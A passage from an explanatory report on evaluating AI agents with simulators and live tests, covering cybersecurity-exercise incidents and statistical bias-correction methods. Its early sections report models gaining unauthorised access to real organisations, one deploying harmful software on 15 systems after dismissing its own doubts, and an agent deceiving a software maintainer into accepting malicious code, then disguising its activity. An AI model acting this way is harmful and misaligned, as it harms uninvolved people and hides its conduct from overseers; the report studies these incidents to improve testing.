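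Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations. When the researchers tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The estimates were still informative, and an independent auditor could use this approach to compare models from several companies.

### Taking the real world for an exercise

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Claude was told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed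 141,006 runs and found that in six of them Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations.

| Model | Runs | What its reasoning showed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually recognised that the target was real | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected the real internet, then decided it was a simulation | Carried on |
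| Internal research model | 1 | Assumed a simulation, later concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. It then published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and mistook the systems' activity for a scripted part of the exercise. The date presumably looked wrong because the model's training data ended earlier. If so, the same mismatch will be present whenever anyone uses the model for real work.

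The false statement in the prompt explains much of the models' behaviour, but probably not all of it. Anthropic concludes that when Claude recognised a real system and continued, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic mentions this reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs it describes, which leaves the other two unexplained. It also thinks Mythos 5 went too far, whatever the model believed. All of this relies on the models' written reasoning, which raises the same doubts as in the blackmail study.

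More realistic replicas may reduce false suspicion in tests, but they could also make models more likely to mistake a real environment for an exercise. Designers of security exercises include convincing details on purpose, so such details are no longer evidence that a model has left the exercise.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but estimating the chance that a model will make the mistake would require counting only the runs in which the connection was open and the model had a reason to use it. The newest model behaved encouragingly, but only in a single run of a different scenario, and Anthropic stresses that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

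### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access during a security challenge. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm.

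| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 per cent by the usual formula. That formula assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. One run could therefore make another more likely to go wrong. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so they shouldn't be counted as 19 separate decisions to misbehave.

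In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. But nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the models ran without the filters that ordinary users get. The runs show that such behaviour can occur and give a rough idea of how often it occurred in this set-up, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is elsewhere.

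AISI also cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, because the evidence so far is mixed. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It may have known that a real person was watching, or it may have been playing an attacker in what it took for a game, but the maintainer had to deal with its actions in either case.

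### How much harm a test may risk

Kyle, the executive in the blackmail study, is fictional, so researchers could run the study hundreds of times without hurting anyone. A live version would need a real executive with a real secret, and no result would justify that. AISI's test involved a real software maintainer who had never agreed to take part. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems defeats the purpose of testing it first, since the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict.

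Sealing off the environment completely also has drawbacks. Testers can't see how an agent would use the internet if it has no access, and the agent may infer from the missing connections that it is in a test. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive reason for granting access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Anthropic suggests that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents.

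Developers could also try to fool the model by telling it that a replica is real. The model may then behave more naturally for a while, but models that learn to expect such tricks will have less reason to believe a true warning that they have reached someone's real computer.

A sealed replica can still test for the mistake that Mythos 5 made. Researchers could tell the agent that it is in a simulation, introduce signs halfway through the run that it has reached the outside world, and record whether it stops. Choosing at random which runs contain the signs would avoid the main weakness of the blackmail comparison. Stopping would be easier to interpret than continuing, though, because an agent that continued might have recognised that the signs were staged.

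## How results from a replica are checked and corrected against live data

A live version of the blackmail study would need a real victim, but researchers can check many other simulated results without endangering anyone. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave lamps the same commands in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home, where a camera recorded whether each lamp changed.

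In each of 240 trials, a program switched a lamp on or off and checked the result after a set delay, sometimes as short as 0.05 seconds. The simulator passed all 240 trials. In the real home, the number of failures depended on what counted as success:

| What counts as success | Failures on the real devices |
|---|---|
| The command is complete at the moment set for checking it | 240 |
| The software reports the right state after the delay | 20 |
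| The camera shows the right state after the delay | 42 |
| The lamp ends up in the right state | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera followed a command to switch off, at delays of up to a quarter of a second. They make up 17.5 per cent of the trials, though that rate reflects the delays the researchers chose. A delay of a fifth of a second is unimportant for a lamp, but it matters more when an agent relies on an early check, for example to confirm that a heater is off before starting the next task. Zhan and colleagues used lamps because they couldn't safely provoke such failures with real burners.

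SimVerity gives one of three verdicts on a simulator's passes:

- Clear means that the evidence from the real devices supports them.
- Abstain means that the evidence is missing or unreliable.
- Escalate means that some of the passes failed on the real devices, so the problem needs attention before release.

Before each session, the researchers checked that the camera could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one. When sunlight or dusk made this impossible, they discarded the session. Counting missing evidence as agreement would have made the simulator look more accurate than it was. They also report every abstention, because leaving out the difficult trials without saying so could produce near-perfect agreement.

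Pairing is harder when an agent chooses its own actions. In one set of 32 physical trials, an agent took the expected action in 23, took a different action in six and did nothing in three. This 72 per cent match was below the 80 per cent that the researchers required, so they did not calculate a failure rate for that agent. Another agent took the expected action in all 32 trials, and the camera showed 12 failures.

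A paired test can be fairly cheap. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a rig on which an agent plays Atari games through a camera and an emulated keyboard. It cost under $400, plus two computers. An agent trained in simulation did far worse on the rig, but one trained on the rig reached about 49 per cent of human-level performance, so the camera and keyboard alone didn't make the games unplayable.

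### Why a second simulator is a weak check

Zhan and colleagues also compared SimuHome with a second simulator, S5-HES, on 160 of the lamp trials. SimuHome passed 30 trials that failed on camera, or 18.75 per cent. S5-HES updates only every 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't judge the 40 trials with the shortest delay. It passed the other 120, of which 21 failed on camera, or 17.5 per cent. The two simulators agreed on every trial that both could judge, so S5-HES caught none of the failures that SimuHome had missed. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial would lower the failure rate by 1.25 points, but only because it would exclude the quarter of trials that S5-HES couldn't judge.

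Different language models make many of the same mistakes when they simulate people. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared their answers with real surveys. The models shared 58 per cent of the variance in their errors. If all six overstated support for a policy by 20 points, they would agree with each other and all be wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues write in their study of customer service that agreement between simulators can show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but it can't replace checking the result with people.

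Zhan and colleagues had more success predicting which passes would fail. They used earlier trials to estimate the risk for each kind of check and command, then tested these estimates on a new set-up in which a door sensor switched a lamp. The estimates beat a simpler forecast in all 11 sessions. But a table of each device's usual delays did better than the estimates in seven of the last eight sessions, when the researchers controlled the daylight with curtains. All of this evidence comes from one home. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false passes, but the cameras there couldn't time changes of less than a second, so those trials can't show whether brief failures like the 42 in the first home also happened there.

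### More simulated runs don't remove bias

A simulated success rate has two kinds of error. Random error arises because a limited number of runs may happen to go well or badly, and it shrinks as researchers add runs. Bias is the difference that remains however many runs they add. If b is the bias, p the simulated success rate and N the number of independent runs, then

typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/N)

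In the customer service study, the agent succeeded with 77.8 per cent of the most favourable simulated customers and 63.6 per cent of real people. If we treat both figures as exact, the bias is 14.2 points. Live runs have no bias of this kind, only random error:

| Number of runs | Typical error, simulated customers | Typical error, real people |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.6 points | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
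| 1,000 | 14.3 points | 1.5 points |

Even a million simulated conversations would leave an error of 14.2 points. To find how many live runs have the same typical error, set the variance of the live average equal to the square of the bias:

0.636 × 0.364 / n = 0.142², so n ≈ 11.5

About 12 live conversations therefore give as accurate an estimate of the success rate as unlimited simulation does. The conversations would have to be independent, with roughly one person on each of 12 randomly chosen tasks. Twelve people attempting the same task would mostly show how hard that task is.

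### When bias cancels

A biased simulator can still compare two agents accurately if it favours them equally. Suppose agent A asks customers for missing details, while agent B depends on customers to volunteer them. The figures are invented:

| Success rate | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With real people | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Simulator that adds 14 points to both | 74% | 64% | 10 points |
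| Simulator that adds 5 points to A and 20 to B | 65% | 70% | −5 points |

The error in the comparison is the difference between the simulator's biases for the two agents. When both biases are 14 points, the error is zero. When the simulated customers volunteer everything, they help B more than A, and B scores higher despite being the worse agent. The biases also can't both be 14 points if one agent is close to the maximum score, since a success rate of 95 per cent can rise by only 5 points.

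A simulated user can also favour one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to excuse a chosen agent's errors and give it warmer feedback, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. In a real test, a simulated user might favour an agent built on the same model without being told to, because language models are known to favour their own output when they act as judges.

Even a large shared bias may improve a comparison less than one might expect. Let c be the share of the error variance that comes from a bias common to both scores. The common part cancels, but what remains of the two errors adds up, so

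variance of the error in the difference = 2(1 − c) × variance of the error in one score

if the remaining errors are independent. The comparison is more accurate than a single score only when c is above one half. In Zerhoudi's survey data, 65 per cent of the variance in the models' shared error was the same in every country. The formula then gives 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, so the typical error should fall to √0.70, or 84 per cent of its original size. Zerhoudi found that the average error fell from 19.9 points for one country's answers to 16.6 for differences between countries, or 83 per cent. The share might be quite different for two agents.

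### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can use a small live sample to estimate the bias and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots in their SureSim method. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Run the agent in simulation on a large number of tasks, N.
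2. Draw a random sample of n further tasks and run the agent on each one both in simulation and live.
3. For each of these n tasks, subtract the simulated result S from the live result L.
4. Add the average difference to the average simulated result from step 1.

estimate = (1/N) Σ S + (1/n) Σ (L − S)

For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 778 of 1,000 simulated tasks. Researchers then run 50 more tasks both in simulation, where the agent succeeds on 39, and with real people, where it succeeds on 32. Its success rate is 14 percentage points lower with real people, so the corrected estimate is 77.8 − 14 = 63.8 per cent.

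If the paired tasks are a random sample from the same population as the rest, this estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is. But it isn't always more precise than ignoring the simulator and averaging the 50 live results. With unlimited simulation, the only random error left is in the correction, whose variance is

[σ²(L) + σ²(S) − 2ρσ(L)σ(S)] / n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the live or simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them across tasks. The live results alone have a variance of σ²(L)/n. The corrected estimate is therefore better only if

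ρ > σ(S) / 2σ(L)

With success rates of 77.8 and 63.6 per cent, σ(S) is 0.416 and σ(L) is 0.481, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.43, which means the simulated and live results must differ on fewer than about 25 per cent of tasks. They must differ on at least 14.2 per cent, because the averages are 14.2 percentage points apart. A simulator that matches the live average but fails on different tasks from the live system can therefore be less useful than one that overstates success by a constant amount.

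### Giving the simulator less weight

A weighted version avoids this condition by multiplying every simulated result by a number λ:

estimate = λ × (1/N) Σ S + (1/n) Σ (L − λS)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 leaves only the live average. With unlimited simulation, the best choice is λ = ρσ(L)/σ(S), which gives a variance of (1 − ρ²)σ²(L)/n, never higher than that of the live average alone.

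The table gives the number of live-only runs that would be as precise as 100 paired runs with unlimited simulation, using the customer service figures:

| Correlation between simulated and live results | Simple version | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 71 | 104 |
| 0.43 | 100 | 123 |
| 0.6 | 141 | 156 |

If the simulator's results don't help predict which tasks will succeed, the simple version wastes almost half of the researchers' live data, while the weighted version wastes none.

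Researchers have to estimate the correlation from the same small live sample, so they may choose a poor weight. Badithela and colleagues also tested control variates, an older method that uses the estimated correlation in a similar way. They warn that the method's margins of error can be too narrow in small samples, and in their tests it became less reliable as they added simulated runs. SureSim uses the unweighted form, with margins of error that are valid for samples of any size.

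The researchers tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials each time. For one control program, the correlation was 0.72, and the method saved over 25 per cent of the physical trials needed for the same precision. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving over 20 per cent. They then left out the hardest of the second program's four starting positions. The correlation dropped to about −0.05, and the simulator no longer helped. The simulator had apparently predicted that one position was harder than the others, but it couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop from the easier ones. A set of customer service tasks that are all about equally hard might cause the same problem.

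Researchers can sometimes raise the correlation without more live tests. Badithela and colleagues simulated 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one and averaged the results, because a single simulated attempt depends too much on luck. Someone testing a customer service agent could likewise run each simulated conversation 20 times.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar protocol for delicate robot tasks. The protocol calculates separate margins of error for the correction and the simulated average, and allots about nine-tenths of the permitted error to the correction, where data are scarce. Badithela and colleagues also tested this two-stage form and found that it needed more simulated runs than their main method.

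### Choosing what people check

The accuracy of the correction depends on how researchers choose tasks for the live sample. If they pick tasks that look interesting, or that volunteers can finish quickly, they will measure the bias on those tasks and apply it to different ones. It is safest to sample randomly from each type of task. If people repeat 25 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 25 of its 50 airline tasks, the shop's average difference should count for 70 per cent of the correction and the airline's for 30 per cent, to match their shares of the full benchmark.

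*Measurement Without Validity* recommends running at least 50 tasks with both simulated and real users, separately for at least two groups of people. That is enough to detect a large bias but not to correct it precisely. If simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.6, a 14-point bias estimated from 50 pairs would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 pairs, more than the number of tasks in τ-bench.

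Disagreement between models is useful for deciding what people should check first, but checking only the doubtful cases would miss many errors. Zerhoudi used disagreement between the six models to find doubtful cases, and it worked better for differences between countries than for single results. When he left out the 20 per cent of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of wrong answers among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle fell from 63.7 to 54.8 per cent.

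Checking only disputed cases would also distort the correction, because the simulators' bias is probably different on those cases. Researchers can allow for this if they know each task's chance of being checked. For example, if they check one in five disputed tasks and one in 20 of the others, each disputed task in the sample should count five times and each undisputed one 20 times. If they check none of the undisputed tasks, no weighting can show how wrong the simulators are when they agree.

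Researchers sometimes apply a correction to people they haven't tested, which is riskier. Zerhoudi measured the bias on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for five others. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. It fell by 12.3 points on the third of questions whose bias was most similar across countries, but by only 1.9 points on the third whose bias was least similar. Using corrections from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points.

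### Errors in the tasks and the grading

Replacing simulated customers with real ones corrects only one part of a test. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that errors compound across three layers: the choice of tasks, the simulation of users and the grading of results. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the shares of useful information that survive each layer, then

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

A test that loses 30 per cent at the first layer, 20 per cent at the second and 25 per cent at the third would keep at most 42 per cent (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). If models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, they may share biases that make even this figure too high.

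The paper presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a proven theorem, and its numbers warrant caution. For τ-bench, it sets V₁ at 0.62 and V₂ at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English. But the first value comes from airline tasks and the second from shop tasks, so their product would describe neither set of tasks. The paper gives no value for the grading layer on any of the four benchmarks it examined. Three of them grade with fixed rules, so there is no second grader to measure agreement with, and nobody has published the comparison with human graders that the fourth would need.

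Errors can also cancel out. If lenient simulated customers add 14 points to a score and an overly strict grader takes 14 off, the total will be right by accident. Fixing only one of the two faults will then make it wrong.

The argument is strongest as a warning that a check on one layer can miss a fault in another. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks. Replacing the simulated customers with real ones wouldn't fix this, because the idle agent would still leave the database unchanged and pass. The difference between live and simulated results on those tasks could then be zero, in which case prediction-powered inference would leave the inflated score uncorrected. To correct all three layers, the live half of each pair has to measure what people care about, such as whether a real customer got the refund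 she was entitled to.

### From a replica to limited live use

Developers can collect such evidence gradually by giving an agent a little authority at first and more as results come in. Zhu and Cai propose widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its operators can limit its authority, detect failures and recover from them safely. They offer this as a guiding principle rather than a tested method. An agent that handles refunds could go through these stages:

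1. In a replica, it decides every case, including attempted fraud.
2. In the live shop, it recommends a decision, but an employee makes the actual one.
3. It issues refunds that the shop can reverse, after an employee approves each one.
4. It handles small refunds alone for a random 1 per cent of customers.
5. The shop raises the limit or the share of customers if the agent does well.

Each stage shows something the previous one couldn't. At the second stage, the agent deals with real requests, but customers respond to the employee's decision, so the shop can't see how they would react to the agent's. At the third stage, the shop should record both what the agent proposed and what the employee approved. Otherwise the agent will get credit for the employee's corrections. Random selection at the fourth stage lets the shop compare the agent's customers with other customers from the same week,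 so a holiday or a sale won't distort the result. If something goes wrong, an environment fork lets developers replay the case with a new version before they continue.

A good result at one stage supports only a modest expansion. Suppose the agent issues 300 refunds without a serious mistake. An agent that made such a mistake 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same (0.99³⁰⁰). If the shop then let that agent issue 10,000 refunds a month, about 100 of them would involve serious mistakes.

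### What correction can't reach

Rare events are the hardest to correct for, because a small live sample will probably contain none. Researchers can stage such an event in a replica as often as they like, but they can't learn from the live sample whether the agent's response in the replica is realistic or how often the event will occur in live use.

The same applies to any behaviour that is absent from the live sample, even if it is common elsewhere. If none of the paid participants lies about a missing parcel, the average difference between live and simulated results contains no information about liars. The margin of error doesn't account for this omission, because it covers only random variation among the kinds of people and tasks the researchers sampled.

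A correction also goes out of date when the agent or its customers change. If developers replace the agent with one that asks more questions, the old correction may be too large, because the new agent depends less on customers volunteering everything. Once customers discover that an agent refunds broken goods without asking for a photograph, more of them will claim that their goods arrived broken. The agent's release causes this change, so no sample taken beforehand could include it.

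Operators can keep sending a random sample of live cases to human reviewers and updating the correction, but this is slow. At a success rate of 63.6 per cent, a margin of error of 5 points either way requires about 356 live results. A shop that reviews 50 cases a week would need about seven weeks, during which the fraudsters could change their methods again.
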